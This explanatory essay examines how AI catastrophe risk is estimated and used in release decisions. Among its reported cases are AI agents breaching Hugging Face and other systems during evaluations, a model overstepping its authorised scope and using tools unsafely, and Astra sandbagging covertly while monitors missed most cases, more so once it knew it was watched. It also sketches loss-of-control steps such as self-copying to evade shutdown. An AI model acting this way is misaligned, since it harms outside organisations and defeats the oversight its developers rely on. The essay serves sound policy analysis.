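Publishing the narratives has risks, and insurers' forms about car bombs may already have similar ones. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might learn from the narratives, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose ones they haven't imagined. They suggest keeping some speculation private, though fewer outsiders could then correct it.

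They also expect writers to favour dramatic events, familiar fields and stories that resemble earlier ones. Hiring varied teams would help, though the same people writing about the same kind of catastrophe year after year may run out of new approaches. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent events, but a newly discovered software flaw can set off a series of attacks, and a power failure can bring down hospitals and banks.

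### A data call for AI, and a pre-mortem

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) takes the idea from theory to policy by proposing that the US government run a yearly data call on AI catastrophes. It notes that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and that at least 90% of the insurers required to take part respond. A voluntary exercise would probably attract fewer insurers. The insurance market Lloyd's of London had 57 firms in its 2023 scenario exercises, while the Treasury's 2017 data call involved an estimated 700 or more.

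They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global, or could set off others, and so not fit a form designed for one city. They answer that insurers already estimate losses from blackouts, cyberattacks and epidemics of claims, whatever the cause, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. This is a fair argument for trying, but a weaker one for relying on the results, because no attack has yet tested the insurers' estimates for Atlanta or Virginia.

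Carpenter and colleagues also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to implausible catastrophes. The terrorism data call can't support this claim because insurers never tell the Treasury which of its scenarios they find implausible.

A release decision also requires an estimate of marginal risk, which insurers are badly placed to supply. The loss from a failed cloud provider is the same whether or not the attackers used a new AI model, so the marginal risk depends on how much more often such failures would happen after the release. Underwriters know about buildings, policies and lost income. Specialists in AI and security would have to estimate the change in frequency, so a second panel is necessary in any case.

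The Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, instead used a "pre-mortem" in October 2026 to examine AI-enabled terrorism, assuming that a disaster had already happened and working backwards to explain it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, described the results in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* in the Harvard Gazette. The group defined a major event using roughly the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53.

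Casper expects the cause of such an event to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a closed model with poor safeguards. He considers the full set of safeguards for closed models, including filters, user monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests, quite strong. Reviewers can therefore check whether a developer's risk model for terrorism includes a pathway through downloaded weights. If it doesn't, it omits one of the two routes that Casper considers most likely.

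According to Casper, open models also follow about six months behind the best closed ones, which affects the baseline. Suppose a closed release would add $40 million of harm evenly over its first year. If an open model with the same abilities appears after six months and attackers can switch to it at once, the second $20 million of harm would happen anyway. A developer who uses this argument should ask whether its own release helped the open model catch up.

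The pre-mortem is less useful for setting a probability. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "something's eventually going to happen", and that there are credible risks within a year or two, if not already. The first statement sets no date, so no later event could prove it wrong. He also suggested that an open model might match the cyber abilities of mid-2026's leading closed models by around Christmas, which is much easier to check.

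### Reconciling a figure with a story

In this invented case, a developer uses a risk model to estimate that a release would add 20 successful ransomware attacks on hospitals a year, at $1.5 million each, for a total of $30 million. A second team writes a narrative in which criminals use the new AI model to attack a software supplier that 300 hospitals share. All 300 lose their records for three weeks, which costs $4 billion and leads to 150 deaths. The writers think the $30 million estimate is absurdly low, while the modellers think the narrative is far-fetched.

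The two teams first have to compare the same quantity. The $30 million is a yearly average that includes only the harm the release adds. The $4 billion is the whole cost of one event that might also happen without the release. The numbers don't contradict each other, and neither team has made an error yet.

The modellers then check whether their formula includes each step of the story. They find that it has no pathway through a supplier and caps the damage from one attack at $10 million. The story is right about this, so the model is incomplete.

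Next, people who know hospitals check the story and report that 100 of the 300 keep a separate copy of their records and would hardly notice. Another 100 could recover in a week, and only the last 100 would need three. This reduces the outage from 900 hospital-weeks to 400. If costs and deaths fall in proportion, the event costs about $1.8 billion and kills about 67 people, so the error in the story had more than doubled the estimated harm.

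For the likelihood, the developer asks two panels. The first sees only a class of event: an attack on a shared supplier that cuts off at least 100 hospitals for a week or more. It puts the yearly probability at 0.5% without the release and 0.8% with it. The second panel reads the full story and gives that exact story a probability of 1.5% with the release. Since the story is one member of the class, it can't be more likely than the class. The panels may simply contain different people with different views, but the gap is in the direction that the conjunction fallacy predicts, so the developer uses the first panel's figures. The release adds 0.3 percentage points:

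$$0.003 \times \$1.8\text{ billion} \approx \$5\text{ million a year}$$

| | Original model | Original story | After reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the supplier attack | Not included | $4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Deaths from the supplier attack | Not included | 150 | 67 |
| Added yearly probability of the supplier attack | 0% | Not stated | 0.3 percentage points |
| Added expected loss from all hospital attacks | $30 million | Not stated | $35 million |

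The expected loss has risen by only a sixth. Suppose the regulator limits added expected loss to $40 million a year and the added yearly chance of any event above $1 billion to 0.1%. The release still meets the first limit, but the added chance of such an event is now three times the second limit. The original model put that chance at zero. The report lists deaths, about one every five years on average, on a separate line.

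The teams should also write down what they couldn't settle. The first panel's estimates of the added probability ranged from 0.05 to 1 percentage point, so the supplier attack could add about $1 million to $18 million a year. The release would meet both limits at the bottom of that range and break both at the top. Unlike another story, a count of how often attackers have disabled shared suppliers, and how often AI helped them, might narrow the range.

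## Testing risk estimates against incidents and independent forecasts

Insurers can check a model of flood damage against decades of flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model without comparing it with real outcomes, yet the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Modellers can still test its individual steps, compare its predictions for common attacks with recorded losses, revise it after near misses, and check whether independent forecasters reach similar figures.

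### Steps, totals and past losses

The individual steps in a risk model are easier to test than its estimate of total risk because they happen more often. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, an attacker who gets past the first stage has about an 11% chance of completing the attack. Suppose a security company reviews 500 cases in which attackers got past that stage. The model predicts about 53 completed attacks, and chance alone would rarely move the count outside the range from 40 to 67. A count of 100 would suggest that the model's probabilities for the later stages are too low. But the count could also be high because victims mostly call the company after an attack has succeeded, so the analyst would need to check how the company got its cases.

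An analyst can learn much less from checking the total, because the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly ransomware losses with 2025 AI ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Either $50 million or $1 billion in recorded losses would fall within that range.

When there are no outcomes to compare, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking how the model behaves. If the total hardly changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters little. If estimates from different groups of experts produce the same ranking of the factors, the model is at least consistent. But a model could pass both checks even if it left out a relevant factor, such as hospitals.

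Backtesting means running a model on a past period and comparing the result with what happened. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions make this possible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, its developers know to look for the error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

Risk estimates can be tested against the FBI's yearly total of losses from cyber-enabled crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of this total from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion.

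Even a precise forecast of a public statistic may reveal little about AI. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate they would reach about $27 billion in 2026, between the two forecasts, and $87 billion in 2031, above both. A modeller who saw losses of $27 billion in 2026 could not tell whether AI had caused the increase or the earlier trend had continued.

Uneven reporting makes the comparison harder still, because the FBI counts only the losses that victims report. If victims report 10% of their losses one year and 12.4% the next, the total rises by 24% even if actual losses stay the same. That increase is as large as the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2026. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also noted that estimates of the damage can vary widely between sources.

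It is often unclear whether AI played a part in an attack. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Suppose investigators find evidence of AI in 60 of 1,000 attacks. The true share could be about 6% if they checked every attack, or about 60% if they checked only 100 chosen at random.

A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. SaferAI measures uplift over attackers who have no useful AI, and there may soon be few of them left. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI. Such studies can measure skill, but they can't show how many more people would turn to crime because of AI.

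A release decision avoids part of this problem because its baseline includes the AI models already available. But the effect of one more model is too small to see in national figures. An extra $70 million of losses would be a third of 1% of the FBI's total for 2025.

### The agent intrusions of 2026

In December 2025, SaferAI's modellers left attacks by AI agents out of their nine scenarios because they expected new kinds of attack to add little to risk over the next year.

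On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it during a cybersecurity evaluation. A brief independent investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April. By October, according to the Harvard Gazette, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia.

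SaferAI's cyber models did not cover these events, because every scenario had a human attacker and the modellers had set the probability of unlisted pathways to zero. Adding a scenario in which criminals use agents would not have fixed this, since no criminal was involved. It is also unclear how to count the attackers, as 700 agents in one evaluation could count as one actor or 700. A better formula might multiply the number of test runs a year by the chance that a run reaches outside systems, the number of systems it reaches and the damage to each.

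The intrusions also happened during testing. A risk model that covers harm only from the day of release would have excluded them even if it had included autonomous agents.

The separate claim that new kinds of attack would make up a small share of the risk may still be right. If the agents breached 500 systems and each breach cost $815,000, SaferAI's figure for a successful ransomware attack on a smaller firm, the total would be about $408 million, or 2% of the losses the FBI recorded for 2025. The breaches would have to cost an average of $4.2 million each to reach 10%.

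Low losses in one year can't prove the claim either. If agents had a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, almost a tenth of the FBI's total. But in 99 years out of 100, that damage wouldn't occur. The intrusions show that the list of scenarios was incomplete, but the share of expected harm remains largely unknown.

Bayes' rule shows how a near miss should change an estimate. Suppose a modeller had thought it 95% likely that serious intrusions by agents were rare, with a 2% chance of at least one in a year, and 5% likely that they were common, with a 60% chance. After a year with such an intrusion, the probability that they are common becomes:

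$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 61\%$$

If a modeller starts with a probability of zero, the estimate will stay at zero whatever happens. A small allowance for unknown pathways therefore lets the modeller revise the estimate after a surprise, even if nobody knows how large the allowance should be.

The modeller must then estimate how close the near miss came to a disaster. The US nuclear regulator has done this since 1979 by calculating the chance of each serious reactor fault leading to core damage. If AI agents break into outside systems ten times a year and each intrusion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling a shared hospital supplier, the yearly probability of that disaster is about 1%. Developers would have to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the 1 in 1,000 estimate, but Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are not well documented.

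Breakthrough Journal published a more sceptical reading of the Hugging Face case. The two contributors, who have long criticised environmental predictions of catastrophe, stress that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in commercial products. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The disabled safeguards are a good reason not to apply the intrusion rate from tests to commercial products, but a weaker reason to leave the tests out of a risk model, because Hugging Face is a real company and developers will keep testing.

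### Why one survey found 0.3% and another over 10%

When few outcomes exist, modellers can compare their estimates with other people's. Two expert surveys seem to disagree widely about the danger by 2030. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the LEAP experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of 24 categories of AI risk. The panel's highest estimate, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, about 72 times the LEAP estimate.

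| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| Event | More than 10% of people alive die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to rights, democracy or privacy |
| Cause | AI of any kind | One category of AI risk at a time |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |
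| Probability by 2030 | 0.3% | 10% or more in 18 categories |

LEAP's event requires the deaths of 10 per cent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, which is at least 800 times the other survey's death threshold. It also has no alternative threshold in dollars, so a purely financial disaster would not count.

LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031. The same survey produced figures of 0.3% and about 15% for similar periods, mainly because the events differ in size.

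The 15% can't directly replace the 0.3%, because many events that kill 50 people would fall far short of a million deaths or $100 billion. If half of the smaller events were large enough to meet Saeri and colleagues' limits, LEAP's estimate on those limits would be about 8%. The definition would then account for a 26-fold difference, leaving a factor of less than three unexplained. If only one in ten were large enough, the estimate would be about 1.5%, and a factor of 14 would remain. Asking the LEAP panel to make a forecast using Saeri and colleagues' exact definition could easily settle how much of the difference comes from the definition.

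Even a 72-fold gap could be consistent if losses had a very fat tail. Under a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.64, more than 1 million deaths is 72 times as likely as more than 800 million.

The way the surveys combined answers probably explains part of the rest. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a few very high answers could have raised the means. They published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

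The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who divide probability among listed options tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20% each. The highest estimate, 21.5%, is close to that. Every category also kept at least 5% when the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards. The experts may have believed these estimates, but one who considered a catastrophe a one-in-1,000 event might also have hesitated to assign it only 0.1 percentage points.

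The 21.5% figure also depends on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. If they add cost-effective ones, the figure falls to 12%.

The panels also differed. Saeri and colleagues' experts specialised in AI risk and rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. Some had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. LEAP draws on a wider mix. The 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

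Forecasters with a record of accuracy often, but not always, give lower probabilities for extreme events than specialists do. LEAP's superforecasters put the chance of the smaller event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. These differences are much smaller than the roughly 50-fold difference between LEAP's answers about the two events, so how the event is defined probably explains more of the gap than the choice of panel.

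Neither survey's lower limits justify a single total for all AI risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the announcement of Saeri and colleagues' study, warns against combining the estimates because the categories overlap.

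People can easily repeat the figure without its definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The experts' estimate also covered financial losses and damage to democracy that involve no deaths.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It reports the median forecast of four leading models from different families, initially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO can repeat hundreds of questions whenever the news or the models change, which would be too much work for a human panel.

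| Deadline | AIRO's probability of an AI catastrophe | LEAP experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not reported |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of the world's population. The first two rows imply that the yearly risk will be about 14 times as high between late 2027 and 2030 as it is now. For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The 0.47% estimate is close to the experts' 0.3%, but this is weak confirmation because AI models learn from published text, including earlier expert forecasts.

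The evidence for trusting AIRO comes mostly from ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity means statistically indistinguishable performance. It compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches and notes that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

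Such benchmarks can't show much about rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. For an event that doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.5% scores 0.000025 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025. The second forecast is ten times as high, but the difference in scores would barely affect an average over hundreds of questions.

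Waiting until 2030 would not do much to test the estimate either. Suppose a critic gives the catastrophe AIRO models a 10% chance of happening by then, compared with AIRO's 0.47%. If it doesn't happen, someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should favour AIRO's by only about 53% to 47%.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses are a better test. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that these forecasts start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and that losses of this size can be observed and may tell us something about larger ones. If far more of these events happened than AIRO predicted, its estimate for the largest catastrophe would deserve less trust. Accurate forecasts of the smaller losses would offer less reassurance about that estimate, because extrapolating from a thousand deaths to 800 million depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.

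Release decisions call for conditional forecasts, predictions of what will happen if something else does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the Institute's staff, reports that AI models were also significantly worse at these about a year earlier, though the staff expected gradual improvement. Long-range forecasts by AI remain largely untested, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If AIRO does too, its risk estimates could be too low. When each model assumed progress at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for the next six months, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by about 42%.

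A good conditional forecast may still fail to measure marginal risk. Suppose a forecaster estimates how much harm will follow if a developer releases a model. The forecaster may reason that the developer would release it only after reassuring tests, and so predict less harm than if the developer held it back. The release would then appear to reduce the danger. To estimate the risk that the release itself adds, the forecaster has to compare releasing the model with holding it back, given the same test results.

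Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that AI models used as experts resemble the systems whose danger they estimate. A model's training could bias its answers, or a misaligned model could give low estimates on purpose.

### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three possible bases for such estimates: past events, theory and personal judgement.

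Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the comparisons people have suggested for extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, give no evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Known physical laws help people estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no validated method behind them.

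They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts open AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose the benefits of those models, and that a probability nobody can justify doesn't provide one.

Their objection is strongest for forecasts of extinction. It still applies to forecasts of the death of a tenth of humanity, but it hardly affects a forecast of next year's losses from cybercrime. They support quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

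Defenders of explicit figures reply that other people can check and correct them. For example, after the Institute announced its panel in *Introducing LEAP*, a reader pointed out that it had described some probabilities as the chances that three scenarios for the speed of AI progress would come true, when they were the chances that each would be the best match for reality. The Institute agreed to correct the report. The reader also suspected a deeper problem with the survey question, which had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. A respondent could be sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario without giving that scenario a 30% chance.

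Written assumptions are open to the same scrutiny, which can reveal inconsistencies that a bare probability would not show. Contributors to Breakthrough Journal examined a 2025 RAND study that ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads. The same study considered extinction through greenhouse gases plausible because an AI system might secretly produce them on a huge scale. The contributors ask why an AI system able to take over that much industry could not also make more warheads.

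This reply works well for definitions, arithmetic and chains of reasoning. It doesn't answer the sceptics' main complaint, because an auditor can find out what LEAP's 0.3% refers to and how the Institute calculated it, and still not know whether the right figure is 0.03% or 3%.

Policy often doesn't depend on that figure. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents $100 million of ordinary cybercrime, a regulator can justify it without mentioning extinction. But if delaying an open release costs $1 billion and prevents only $200 million of ordinary losses, it must also reduce expected losses from catastrophe by $800 million to break even. At the US value of $14.2 million per death, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would cost about $11 quadrillion. The delay would then break even if it reduced the probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 14 million, a change too small for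 any survey or dashboard to measure.

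## How estimates are used when a release is approved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. It published a long account of the model's abilities and safeguards, but its assessment of severe harm does not estimate a probability or an expected amount of harm. The published case for the release is based on capability thresholds, tests of the safeguards and the judgement of the company's leadership.

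### How OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for each. A model's cyber abilities are Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber abilities. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was at that level.

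Both tests concern ability, and applying them took judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without advice. It produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI took the more cautious reading by assigning the Critical level.

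For biology, OpenAI mostly compared Astra's scores with those of specialists. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for the High level, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. It fell short of all four thresholds for the Critical level. OpenAI set three of those four after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. OpenAI does not connect the scores to an amount of harm, so a reader can't tell whether a model just below the thresholds would add ten or ten thousand expected deaths a year.

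When a model reaches a level, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which AI News describes as a team of internal safety leaders, read an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision. Outside organisations tested the model, but OpenAI judged the results itself. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but gave no number for "sufficiently", so a reader can't tell from this conclusion whether the remaining chance of such harm is nearer one in 100 or one in a million.

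OpenAI's analysis contains part of a risk model. It considers three cyber catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that attackers need. SaferAI's experts answered these questions with numbers, but OpenAI publishes no numerical answers. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits.

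There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. Other people can check whether a model breaks into a browser by repeating the test, but they can't check an estimate of catastrophic harm that way. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning about Astra and its release, which is little time to recruit experts, elicit hundreds of estimates and reconcile them. If the resulting range had been as wide as SaferAI's for ransomware, OpenAI's leadership would still have had to use its judgement.

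#### Safer than the last model

Many of the figures OpenAI did publish compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

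These comparisons are useful, but they don't show that releasing Astra adds less harm than releasing Sol did. If serious misbehaviour per task falls by half, but customers give the new model three times as many tasks and each incident does twice the damage because the model is more capable, total harm triples. The refusal rate also can't be used in a risk model as a measure of how effective the safeguards are, because it was measured without the filters OpenAI adds in its products, on prompts OpenAI designed to defeat earlier models.

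Which of two models appears safer can also depend on the test. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be right, since a model can respect explicit restrictions in one setting and overstep its task in another.

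All of these tests depend on the model not hiding what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to perform badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases in one test and none in another. Neither test shows whether Astra would do this without being told to. In a separate test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy. Nobody told Astra to hide anything, but a monitor caught it less often once it knew that the monitor was reading its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A quantitative risk model would have the same problem because it relies on the same test scores, but it could at least include a probability that the scores are too low.

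### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between persistence and restraint. Neither account gives a numerical estimate of risk.

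OpenAI was applying a limit on behaviour here. Such a limit works well when testers can observe the danger directly, because nobody has to estimate how often an unauthorised action would cause injury or loss. But neither account explains where the limit is, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was from meeting it or whether a later version does.

Words such as "low" cause the same problem. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader might take that to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and another a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, a hundredfold difference in expected harm.

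### What the European code requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, must assess each serious risk from their most advanced models. They must model the risk using written scenarios of how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and then determine whether it is acceptable. They may release a model only if each risk is acceptable.

The estimate that the Code requires can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore comply without giving a number, by rating a catastrophe "unlikely" with a "high" impact, provided that its methods are state of the art.

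Developers have similar freedom in deciding what risk is acceptable. Under the Code, they define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and may add estimates of harm. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Developers must also leave a safety margin and judge the overall risk as well as each individual risk. But they choose the tiers themselves, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models without either breaking the Code. They must report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, which may see estimates that the public does not.

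This flexibility is useful because a compulsory percentage for loss of control would probably be a guess, and a developer might take more care over a well-argued description. But nobody can add or compare these descriptions. If five companies each report a "moderate" cyber risk, the AI Office can't tell whether Europe's total risk is moderate or alarming.

Companies' own policies do little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent review of developers' policies for managing severe risks, found the basic inputs to risk management underdeveloped across the industry. Companies kept discretion at the most important decision points, and most had no independent oversight of safety decisions. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The reviewers thought that companies could improve substantially by copying their competitors'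 best practices, which suggests that much of the weakness is a matter of choice.

### From a limit on harm to a rule for releases

Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to give risk estimates a larger role in these decisions. The groups differ mainly in how much they trust the estimates.

#### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would use a limit on harm to help set capability thresholds, and the same calculation can show how strong the safeguards must be above each threshold.

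Suppose a regulator allows up to $100 million of added harm a year from cyberattacks. A risk model estimates that an AI model without safeguards adds $50 million if it scores 40 on some test, $100 million if it scores 50 and $400 million if it scores 70. The capability threshold is then 50, and a model that scores 70 needs safeguards that prevent at least three-quarters of that harm. Staff can apply this rule to each new model without running the risk model again.

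An error in the risk model carries over into the rule. If the true harm at each score is three times the estimate, even an AI model that scores 40 exceeds the limit, and one that scores 70 needs safeguards that prevent about 92% of the harm. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would also let decision-makers consider the estimates directly, as one factor among several, with more weight if the estimates become more reliable.

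The case for explicit limits holds even if the estimates are imperfect. A company that has chosen its limit in advance will find it harder to rationalize the risk once a profitable model is ready. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently, because it can see whether cyberattacks or biological weapons account for more of the permitted harm. The method's weakness is that its thresholds go out of date, and someone has to notice when they do. If criminals learn to use AI better or hospitals improve their backups, a score of 50 no longer corresponds to $100 million.

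#### Sorting models into tiers

In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The paper proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Each tier would have its own safeguards, and a developer that couldn't bring a system down to an acceptable tier would not deploy it. Developers would repeat the classification from before training until after release.

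In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable but a 95% chance might not, while for a serious harm, a 1% chance might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. This approach sets a separate limit for each severity, so it is closer to Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve than to a limit on the average. They expect it to suit cybercrime best, because analysts have a baseline to measure against and small AI-assisted attacks on weak systems will probably give some warning before large ones on strong systems.

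Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios for risks whose numerical estimates would have enormous ranges, such as loss of control. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. For an AI agent that escapes its operators' control, the lowest tier might be ignoring an instruction in a test, the next might be copying itself to another machine, and the highest might be running on many companies' servers where nobody can shut it down. Reviewers can check for these steps without agreeing on a probability. But the tiers fail if the danger arises without the early steps, and they depend on people choosing the scenarios well. If even scenarios are impossible, Caputo and colleagues would fall back on capability thresholds.

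Their illustrative percentages also show a problem with judging risks one at a time. If an AI model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in each of six independent ways, each risk is acceptable on its own, but the chance of at least one such harm is almost 6%, which is above the level they call unacceptable.

#### Prohibitions before probabilities

Touzet and colleagues propose combining limits on probability with firm guarantees, as older industries do. In one arrangement they outline, a regulator requires developers to model their risks, and independent experts audit the models. Before certifying a release, the regulator compares the results with limits it has already set.

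A prohibition would apply before any calculation. For example, a regulator could forbid the release of any model with Critical cyber abilities unless the developer can shut it down within minutes. A developer that didn't meet this condition couldn't win approval with a low estimate of expected harm. OpenAI applied a rule of this type internally when it paused all work with Astra that did not comply with its new security controls, regardless of each task's estimated danger.

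A strict prohibition has the advantage that an optimistic assumption can't overturn it. Checking whether a shutdown mechanism exists is also easier than checking whether a probability is correct. But a prohibition works only for things developers can check, such as whether a control is missing, and not for how the AI model will behave. It could also block a very useful model because of a minor defect in one control.

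### Why one in a billion doesn't transfer

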